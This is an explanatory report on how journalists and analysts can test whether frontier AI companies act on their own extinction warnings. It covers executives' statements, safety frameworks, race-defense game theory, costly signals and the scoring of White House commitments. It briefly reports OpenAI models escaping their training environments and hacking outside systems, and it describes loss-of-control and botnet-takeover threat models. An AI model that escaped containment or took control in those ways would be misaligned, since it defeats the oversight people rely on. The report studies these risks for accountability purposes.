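# Testing whether AI companies act on their own warnings of catastrophe

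## What AI companies have warned of, and why the warnings are doubted

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are programs that learn from very large amounts of data to write text and software and, increasingly, to carry out long tasks without supervision. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023, the heads of several frontier developers have said publicly that the technology they are building could end human life. They have kept building it, and many people doubt that they mean what they say. But a company that believes such a warning has reason to behave in particular ways, and a journalist or analyst can check whether it does.

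The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is led by Sam Altman; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was founded by Dario Amodei and others who had left OpenAI; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, led by Demis Hassabis. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models, as do Mistral in France, led by Arthur Mensch, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in China. It is not always clear which companies count as frontier developers. Mistral, for example, does only if Mensch was roughly right when he told French radio in October 2026 that it was only a few months from catching the American leaders (Journal du Net, *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*, 2026).

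An extinction warning is a public statement that AI could kill all or nearly all humans, or permanently take control from them. Most such warnings concern loss of control or misuse. Loss of control could begin when developers build a system that outperforms people at most work, including AI research. That system could help build a better successor, which could do the same, until people can no longer correct or switch off what they have made. Researchers call this repeated process recursive self-improvement. Misuse means that a person uses a capable model to kill people on a mass scale, for instance by designing a pathogen with it.

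### The statement of May 2023

The most widely cited extinction warning is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published on May 30, 2023. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". News outlets quoted it in full, including DW in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Other signatories include Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer; Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei; two co-founders of xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu; Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott; and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern neural networks. The organizers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact,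 according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so a signature is firmer evidence of what a person endorsed than a remark in an interview.

The sentence contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about. The center kept it short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks and to let experts see how many of their colleagues shared that concern. A signatory could fully agree with it and still hold almost any view on how fast to build AI.

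### Where the companies stand

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected what the companies and their leaders had said about extreme risks. The institute has taken a side in the debate. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in frontier training, as Axios noted in *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds*. But its survey gives sources for most of the remarks it quotes, so readers can check those. The table summarizes the survey.

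| Company | Signatories of the 2023 statement, as the institute lists them | How the company and its leaders speak about extreme risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive, president, two other co-founders | Warn regularly and without prompting |
| OpenAI | Chief executive, a board member, a co-founder | Sometimes warn; Altman's tone had become more optimistic by 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Chief executive, a co-founder, chief operating officer | The laboratory's leaders warn in interviews; Google's leaders do not |
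| xAI | Two co-founders | Musk has warned since 2014; the company publishes nothing on the subject |
| Meta | None | Leaders rarely discuss extreme risk, and dispute it when they do |
| DeepSeek | None | Some staff have begun to discuss it; the founder rarely speaks in public |
| Z.ai | None | Chief executive signed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
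| Alibaba Cloud | None | Rarely discuss it |

Only some of the alarming remarks in such a survey are warnings of extinction. Musk clearly gave one in September 2023, when he told US senators that there was "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all". Amodei described smaller catastrophes when he warned Congress in 2023 that AI could help people create biological weapons within two or three years, and when he spoke in 2025 of threats to "the lives of millions of people".

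Meta's leaders have mostly played down the risk of extinction. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, called talk of an existential threat "complete B.S." in October 2024. Mark Zuckerberg was milder in a podcast interview that year. He listed deception by AI systems among "longer-term theoretical risks", but he found the worry about biological weapons reasonable and said he lay awake over the thought of an untrustworthy government or company having a very strong AI. By September 2026 he was arguing that the market would take care of safety, because customers will not want AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) that disobey them. He wrote that companies therefore have "a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned", meaning more faithful to what people want. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the post in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need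 an industry-wide slowdown*.

Mensch has gone further and attacked the warnings themselves. In June 2026 he accused American rivals of "marketing de la peur", or fear marketing, a phrase in the headline of franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). On September 29 he told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (quoted in Constantin, *A cover for the negligence*, 2026). He acknowledged in the same interview that agents "can go and do things that you do not expect", and Mistral gives its business customers systems to monitor them. He has a commercial interest in reassuring people about the larger danger, as his rivals do in raising alarm. Mistral had announced a €3 billion fundraising that month to train bigger models and catch up with its rivals.

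### Warning in one room, reassurance in another

Executives within a single company can emphasize different risks. In October 2023 Hassabis told the *Guardian* that the world must take AI's risks "as seriously as other major global challenges", citing climate change as an example. In February 2025 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, which owns Hassabis's laboratory, told an international summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

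Altman's record, which the Future of Life Institute traces over ten years, is longer and less consistent. In 2015 he said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us" and urged the Senate to adopt federal licensing and outside audits for AI. In May 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. In a post that year, *The Gentle Singularity*, he predicted that living through the arrival of superintelligence "will feel impressive but manageable". That November OpenAI published recommendations that again called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic".

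Amodei has also shifted his emphasis, though less widely. In October 2025 he issued a statement on Anthropic's commitment to American leadership in AI, with the motto "human progress, not peril". Three months later he wrote in an essay that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". He also distanced himself in the essay from "doomerism", whose language in 2023 and 2024 had struck him as "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

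Contrasting statements like these are weak evidence of bad faith, because two people at one company can disagree and someone can change his mind in ten years. They are a good reason to record who spoke, when and to which audience before calling a statement a company's position.

### Frameworks, commitments and pause pledges

Frontier developers have also made promises about what they will do, and the promises vary a good deal in how much they pin down.

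A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February and September 2025 to account for more extreme dangers, including "rogue AI". In December 2025, Axios reported the institute's finding that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had published no framework, and that Meta's and xAI's frameworks included no commitments to safety monitoring.

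A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company can break without legal penalty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made one for Anthropic, promising to admit embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who have lasting, employee-like access and check the company's safety practice. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026), they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and OpenAI has made the same commitment. Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Until a government does, the arrangement depends on each company keeping its promise.

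A pause pledge is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if it reaches a stated danger level before safeguards are ready. OpenAI came close to making one in its November 2025 recommendations, where it wrote that "no one should deploy superintelligent systems" before learning how to keep them reliably aligned and under control. But OpenAI gave no test for deciding when a system counts as superintelligent or when control is good enough. It also mentioned only deployment, so training could continue, and it addressed the rule to everyone without saying what OpenAI itself would halt.

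A company can hold back a particular product without first pledging to pause. Meta delayed its Muse agent in 2026 over safety and security concerns, according to Zuckerberg. OpenAI canceled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on September 28, 2026, and said the model did not meet its safety standards.

### September 2026

The warnings became more urgent in September. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Over the summer, OpenAI models had escaped their training environments and hacked outside systems. Amodei published his essay on September 12, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing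 the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Altman and Musk backed him the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown three days later, and so did Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The appeals continued into the winter. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleading for strict limits on a single day.

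### Why build it, then?

People who hear these warnings often ask why companies are building a technology that they say may kill us. Amodei answers that holding back would deprive humanity of the benefits, such as cures for most major diseases, or would leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Many listeners, including some in the US government, suspect other motives behind the warnings. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, told technology companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, has warned of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering.

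Suspicions about the warnings take three common forms, which the blogger Alexander (2026) describes and disputes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. One is that the warnings are a sales pitch, because customers may reason that a system capable of killing everyone must also be capable of running their office. Another, the distraction hypothesis, is that talk of extinction lowers concern about AI's current harms, such as plagiarism and heavy water use. The most popular is regulatory capture, in which a regulated company shapes the rules to benefit itself and burden its rivals. Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026) reported in *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* that Mistral and other European firms made a charge of this kind in September 2026, accusing American competitors of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance.

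## Turning a warning into a claim that can be checked

Charges like these concern motive, which outsiders cannot observe. Outsiders can instead work out how a company would act if it believed its own warning, and compare that with how it does act. This requires a warning specific enough for evidence to count for or against it, and many are too vague. The first step is to establish exactly what the speaker has claimed.

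### Forecasts, promises, descriptions and appeals

Amodei's September essay on pacing contains four kinds of statement, and each calls for different evidence.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability and a date. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That gives a window of March to September 2027. Because he was forecasting an ability, the absence of such a takeover in 2027 would not prove him wrong. Tests of what the models can do would be better evidence.

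Forecasts of extinction are even harder to score. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Even if a 10 percent forecast is right, humanity will probably survive, so survival would be only weak evidence against it, and after extinction nobody would be left to check. Analysts can still compare the forecast with other estimates. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate is therefore not far out of line with other researchers' views, though it could still be wrong.

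A promise commits a named party to doing something. Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, and a reporter can check this by asking whether the evaluators have arrived, what they may see and whether they may publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight promises that the White House secured from AI companies in 2023.

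A description is a claim about present practice. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction of our efforts" to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them. That could mean 5 percent or 50. A tester could work out the fraction from headcounts, budgets and shares of computing power. If the company will not supply these figures, the tester should record the claim as "could not check" rather than "false".

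An appeal is a request for someone else to act, such as Amodei's call for governments and rival companies to coordinate on limits, so the speaker cannot break it as they could a promise. The useful evidence is whether the company does its own part and what its lobbyists ask for when legislators consider a bill.

Companies often mix the four, and a careless reader can mistake a hope for a promise. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates them more clearly than most corporate documents. It distinguishes plans that the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from roadmap goals, which are "not hard commitments", and from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

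An appendix adds promises that depend on competitors' progress. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. Anthropic decides whether the condition holds, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. An outsider would therefore struggle to show that the promise had ever taken effect.

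### Who is speaking

Hubinger posted his estimate in support of Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned, and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also backed Coxon but said he was speaking in a personal capacity. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Their remarks are good evidence that some senior staff are frightened, but neither man can commit Anthropic to anything by posting.

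They are weaker evidence of how widely colleagues share the fear. In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), a post written only on his own behalf. He gave a double-digit probability that AI destroys humanity's future. He also thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the median person at the company, leaders included. Hubinger's "we" may therefore cover a wide range of opinion.

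Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his promise about evaluators on his personal website, but he named Anthropic as the party making it, so it is fair to hold the company to it. A share prospectus carries more weight, because a company that misleads investors can be sued. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose their risks to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Nolan noted that for OpenAI and Anthropic these might include existential ones. But fear of lawsuits also leads lawyers to list remote dangers, so a warning in a prospectus does not prove that anyone at the company is worried about it.

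### What a company that believed its warning would do

Before looking at the evidence, the analyst should write down what a company would have to do if it believed its warning, because almost any conduct can look consistent or hypocritical to someone who already has an opinion. The analyst can then ask whether a company that did not believe the warning would have taken the same actions anyway. Any action it would have taken is weak evidence of belief.

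On nearly any view, a company that believed its warning would describe the danger to legislators and investors as it does to the public, and would test its own models for it. It would also support rules that bound itself as well as its rivals, and have some idea of what would make it stop developing AI. Even a company that feared extinction would not necessarily stop, for reasons explained in the next part of this section.

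Carlsmith set out a similar standard for Anthropic, his new employer. He thought the company should be ready to join efforts to keep anyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do so safely. Until then, it should be "extremely vigilant" about the risk that its own work adds. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if its competitors did not, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

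The stopping point is hard to specify. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave his personal answer in an interview that a reader quoted under Carlsmith's post. He said he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, he would ask what a pause could accomplish, given that governments and other companies might take the announcement seriously or might laugh and carry on. This is reasonable, but it gives outsiders no test they could apply in advance.

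Passing such a test would show only that a company acts as if it believes its warning. The warning itself could still be mistaken.

### The race defense

Building the technology is the conduct hardest to reconcile with an extinction warning. The usual justification is that others will build it anyway, so a careful developer should be among the leaders. Anthropic makes this argument in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document it uses to shape its models' values. *Claude's Constitution* calls the company's position "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

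The bet depends on three premises. The first is that staying out would change little. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." The second is that a careful company can do more good at the frontier than behind it. Anthropic argued in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that the most serious problems might appear only in near-human-level systems, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It has since added that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The third premise is that the good a careful company does outweighs any danger it adds to the race.

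Amodei has changed his view of how much the race can be slowed. In that essay, early in 2026, he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", though he thought it could be slowed slightly. By September he wrote that companies must slow down, for new reasons that included faster progress and the summer's hacking incidents. Still, if governments and companies can agree to slow down, powerful AI is not "coming regardless".

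Some critics deny that the situation is a race in the relevant sense. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argued in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that many people can be building AI very fast even if speed isn't each one's best selfish strategy. Only that incentive would excuse imposing large risks on others or giving up on persuading them to slow down.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) makes the point with a model in which two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. Winning is worth *W*, and losing to the other side is worth −*W*. Whoever builds it loses control with probability *q*, in which case each side gets −*D*. If both pause, each gets zero. A side that builds while the other pauses has an expected payoff of (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, so it does better to pause as well if *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning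 is good, that threshold is 10 percent.

Above the threshold, each side does best to hold back as long as it is sure the other will too, so the practical problem is verification. (Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Below the threshold it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by building regardless of what the other does.) Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more. By this reasoning, a company head with such an estimate has reason to work on ways of checking rivals, and to say publicly that his company would stop if its rivals did.

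The threshold depends heavily on values, though. It rises to 50 percent for someone who thinks victory would be as good as doom would be bad. Another difficulty, according to Carlsmith, is that some developers seem to intend to continue whatever anyone else does, and restraint by others will not persuade them to hold back.

Other critics accept that there is a race and argue that each new company makes it worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modeled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry moves faster, and the risk of doom if someone succeeds goes up. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. The model therefore counts against the race defense, but it also suggests that a company can keep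 racing while sincerely believing its own warning. One limitation is that the model holds total resources fixed, whereas a real newcomer may bring in new money.

An entrant could also add to the danger through its effect on rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind drove players toward the unsafe choice. If companies behave like the players, a careful company that takes the lead may make its competitors less careful. A laboratory game is weak evidence about how companies behave, but the mechanism is plausible. Knowledge also leaks, and an article in Lawfare argues that rivals copy and reverse-engineer AI advances so quickly that racing ahead often speeds the rivals up.

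### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that without a certain company the risk of catastrophe is 12 percent. The company has a 25 percent chance of leading the field, and if it leads, its caution cuts the risk by 4 percentage points. Its arrival also speeds up the race, which adds *a* percentage points of risk whether or not the company leads, because rivals that have sped up do not slow down again if it falls behind.

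The expected benefit of entry is 0.25 × 4, or 1 point. Total risk with the company is therefore

12 − 1 + *a* = 11 + *a*.

The company's entry lowers the total risk only if *a*, the risk it adds, is less than 1 percentage point. If it adds half a point, the total falls from 12 percent to 11.5 percent, and the race defense succeeds. If it adds 2 points, the total rises to 13 percent, and the world would have been safer without the company, even though it is careful and well-meaning.

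That limit doesn't depend on the original 12 percent. Someone who estimated 8 or 40 percent would also get 1 point, as long as a careful leader still removed 4 points. Whether the company should exist therefore depends on its chance of leading, the benefit of leading and the risk it adds, rather than on the overall probability of doom. If the chance of leading were 50 percent, the company could add up to 2 points. With the original chance of leading, if leading cut the risk by only 2 points, the limit would drop to half a point.

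Companies readily describe the good that a careful leader could do, but rarely estimate the added risk. In a 2023 essay, Anthropic acknowledged that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology and said it must make every effort to avoid that, but did not estimate the size of this effect. Andy Matuschak complained in his published notes that the essay did not discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories, or the incentives on its founders and funders to accelerate. Anthropic's 2026 constitution presents the company's bet without estimating the odds. Carlsmith weighed the harm of "exacerbating race dynamics" against the good that Anthropic could do and judged the company a net benefit, but he gave no number and was less sure than he would have liked.

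A reporter can ask a company how much sooner its rivals have released models because of it, and how it knows. This is hard to measure, and a company is not dishonest for lacking a precise estimate, but without at least a rough one, the race defense is incomplete.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker. It may be true, but it is weak evidence of belief because a company that did not believe it could say it just as easily. A costly signal is an act that requires enough sacrifice that a company would be unlikely to do it unless it meant what it said.

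A signer risks little by endorsing a one-sentence statement about extinction. Speaking up for regulation looks riskier, and Amodei reported that many people had told him it could bring unfavorable treatment from the government. But he also reported that Anthropic's valuation had grown more than sixfold in the year it had been speaking up, so any political backlash seems to have done the business little harm.

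Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's 2023 brief for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, sets out four ways to make a signal costly. Their definition is a little broader, since it also covers statements that carry a penalty only if the speaker goes back on them. They wrote about governments as well as companies, but all four ways apply to frontier developers.

A company can tie its hands by making a public commitment that it would be embarrassed to break, such as a pause pledge. The pledge's strength depends on people remembering it and on the company being unable to rewrite it easily. A company can also sink costs, which means spending money up front that it can't recover. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, which presumably lost it customers and publicity. This is Anthropic's own account, however,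 and the company began releasing Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

Installment costs come later and recur, as they would for a company that let outsiders inspect it every year. Reducible costs come up front, but the company can recover them over time. Research into how models work internally is an example, because it costs money now but may later lead to a better product. A company with no fear of human extinction might therefore fund it too.

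*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests another test, which it calls fakeability, or how easily a company could send the signal without doing what it stands for. Giving an outside reviewer the right to publish unwelcome findings is harder to fake than announcing a safety team.

Declining to act can also count against a company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but wrote that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Postponing a share sale would have been a costly signal, but a defender could reply that the whole plan is to stay at the frontier, which takes money. This race defense can excuse almost any profitable decision. The most informative acts are therefore those for which it offers no excuse, whether or not the company does them, such as telling investors plainly about the danger or backing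 a rule that slows the company and its rivals equally.

Individuals send signals too. Coxon gave up a job. Carlsmith decided to accept Anthropic shares for the time being, partly to give the money away and partly for himself and his family. He acknowledged that shareholders lose money when a company chooses safety over sales, and that this could bias them. His candor helps readers judge what he writes, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

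### Why three articles can be one source

Triangulation means checking a claim against several sources that do not depend on one another. Several articles may share a single source. When Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026, three articles discussed it: *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (Business Today, 2026), *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026, in *Fortune*), and *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026, in Lawfare). They all describe the same document, so they count as one source on what Anthropic believes about the danger. Similarly, three articles based on one press release will all be wrong if the release is wrong.

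Going back to the original also shows the exact wording. Anthropic wrote that AI might be among "the most world-altering and potentially dangerous technologies in human history." The headline mentioned the danger but left out "world-altering" and some of the hedging.

A good test of a source's independence is whether it would have reported the same thing if the company had been mistaken or lying. Someone who had only read the company's announcement would have, but the victim of a hack or an inspector with access to the company's records might not have. Hubinger and Marks fall somewhere in between. They know the company from the inside and risked annoying their employer, but they both work for it and were responding to the same post by Coxon.

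Official-looking reports need the same care. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI welcomed the risk reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026 but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". A risk report and a news story about it should count as one source.

### The evidence table

An evidence table has one row for each claim. Its columns are the speaker's name, the exact words, the date, the action those words imply, the evidence found, the company's reply and the verdict.

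The exact words matter because paraphrase can turn one kind of statement into another. The campaign group ControlAI keeps a list of companies' broken promises and inconsistencies, *Artificial Guarantees*. One entry attributes to Anthropic a promise that it "will not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities", and contrasts this with the release of a model that Anthropic advertised as outperforming its competitors. The list gives no date or exact quotation for the promise. In *Core views*, Anthropic made the narrower statement that it generally does not publish its capabilities research, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." That statement describes a practice and the reason for it, so the later release is in tension with the reason but does not break a promise.

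*Core views* also contains a much easier statement to score, its plan for what amounts to a pause pledge. The row below, laid out vertically to fit the page, uses two outside readings of the 2026 policy, one by GovAI and one by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | Anthropic planned "externally legible commitments" that it would "only develop models beyond a certain capability threshold if safety standards can be met" |
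| Date | March 8, 2023 |
| Implied action | Publish the commitment, then hold back any model that passes the threshold before the standards are met |
| Evidence found | Anthropic published its first policy on September 19, 2023. In October 2024 it restated a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. On February 24, 2026 it rewrote the policy, and its firm promises to delay now depend on what competitors do. Mowshowitz counts this as abandoning earlier commitments. GovAI thinks it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow |
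| Company's reply | Anthropic calls the problem one of collective action: if it paused while others went ahead, the world could end up less safe. It would still "strongly consider pausing" in other cases |
| Verdict | Plan carried out in 2023; unconditional commitment withdrawn in 2026 |

Anthropic's own documents are enough to establish what the policy said and when it changed. Whether the company kept the commitment while it was in force is a separate claim, which needs its own row and evidence from outside the company.

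The company's reply in this row comes from its published policy. A reporter should also ask the company to respond to the draft verdict, and record its answer or the lack of one. Readers may disagree about whether the race defense justifies Anthropic's change of course or whether the change was a betrayal, but both sides can accept the verdict because it records what happened to the commitment without judging the company's reasons.

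## Scoring companies' promises against what they disclose

Each row of an evidence table records the verdict on one promise by one company. A scorecard combines several hundred such rows, filled in by the same rules for many companies, and shows which companies keep more promises and which kinds of promise the whole industry neglects. Two large scorecards cover the frontier developers. One uses yes-or-no scores for fixed wording, and the other uses grades from a panel of experts. Their headline numbers depend on choices that news stories seldom mention.

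### Thirty questions about eight promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House about safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues checked, using only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024. They left out leaks, news reports and outside analysis, partly so that each company controlled the evidence used to judge it.

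The promises were too vague to score as written. One was a commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children". Wang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 indicators, each a passage from the White House text, and wrote criteria for meeting each one. They gave each of the 16 companies a one or a zero on every indicator, for 480 scores in all.

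Two of the authors independently scored all 480, justifying each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363, or 76 percent, which they call substantial agreement, though two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. All four authors then settled the other 117 by discussion, and tightened their criteria as disagreements came up. That is practical, but scorers who have already seen the evidence may adjust the criteria to fit it. An analyst can reduce that risk by using the published criteria or by writing new ones before searching.

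The first seven companies' promises covered only models more powerful than any yet released. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024. A company could reply that its promise did not cover that model, so an analyst should record the scope of each promise alongside it in the evidence table.

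### From the wording to a score

The third promise concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The promise matters a great deal to a company that thinks its models could help someone kill large numbers of people. It yields three indicators.

| Words of the promise | What counted as meeting it | Who met it |
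|---|---|---|
| "storing and working with the weights in an appropriately secure environment" | Security controls for the weights in particular; good general cybersecurity was not enough | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| "a robust insider threat detection program" | A program that covers the company's models or AI services | Anthropic |
| "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" | Limits on access to the weights; limits on access to code or data were not enough | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

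Anthropic met the first indicator because it had described controls designed to protect the weights, including a requirement that two people take part in sensitive steps. It met the second because its safety framework mentions an insider risk program. It missed the third because the framework describes tools for managing access but does not specify that they restrict access to the weights. It therefore scored two out of three, or 67 percent, for the promise. The indicators test what a company has written down, so mentioning an insider risk program earns the point even if the program barely exists.

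Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each score two thirds on this promise, and Amazon and Google each score one third. If the other 11 companies score zero, the average is

(3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) ÷ 16 = 17 percent.

The study's summary gives this figure, but its results section gives 23 percent. The difference comes from one company, Palantir, which sells data software. As far as the authors know, Palantir does not develop frontier models, and their detailed tables give it full marks by default. That raises the average to 23 percent and leaves ten companies at zero. Excluding Palantir seems fairest, since the promise does not apply to it, and gives an average of 18 percent.

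### Adding the scores up

A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators that it meets. OpenAI came first with 25, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple met four indicators, or 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. OpenAI's one-indicator lead over Anthropic means little, since two careful scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of the scores.

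Counting every indicator equally gives more weight to promises that have more indicators. The promise on public reporting has seven, and the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws has two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. If each of the eight promises counts equally, the average company scores 49 percent rather than 53, and Microsoft overtakes Google by 74 percent to 72. Either method is defensible if the scorer says which one they used.

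Points awarded by default distort the totals more. Half of the 16 companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, yet each received all four points for labeling AI-made sound and images. Anthropic was one of them. It met 20 of the 26 indicators that applied to it, which is 77 percent rather than 80. Palantir's score falls from 47 percent to 30 without the default points, because they made up half of its 14 points.

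Many of the indicators also have nothing to do with extinction. For example, a company can earn points by offering AI courses to students, which doesn't show whether it believes its own warnings. An analyst can pick out the indicators that do bear on catastrophe, including six on weight security and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do. OpenAI and Anthropic each met five of the six, Google and Microsoft three, and Amazon and Meta two. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had described red-teaming that covered every danger on the White House's list, which includes biological weapons and models that copy themselves. This fits the idea that companies whose leaders warn of catastrophe pay more attention to it than Meta, whose leaders dispute the danger. The evidence is modest, though, because it covers only what companies chose to publish.

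### What a zero means

A zero means that the scorers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. Apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish proof of anything, and some have good reason to keep security arrangements private. The zeros that eleven companies, including Meta, received on weight security therefore do not show that they broke their promise or left their weights unguarded. It would be close to accurate to say that the eleven published no evidence of keeping the promise, though Palantir arguably had nothing to prove.

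A score of one can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also acted against them. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A scorer with more time could use four marks instead of two: documented, contradicted, no public evidence, and not applicable. This would distinguish Meta's silence on security from a proven failure, and Palantir would not earn points for promises that never concerned it.

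Companies sometimes score themselves higher than researchers do. Meta thought that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information with governments and other companies. The researchers disagreed because they gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Such disagreements belong in the column for the company's reply, where readers can decide which reading of the promise is more natural.

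The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Forum membership itself earned two of the information-sharing points, which account for at most 7 percentage points of that gap. The members may also simply be bigger companies that would publish more regardless of their promises.

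### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies much more on judgment. Its fourth edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from news reports and outside research as well as company documents, and sent every company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew about.

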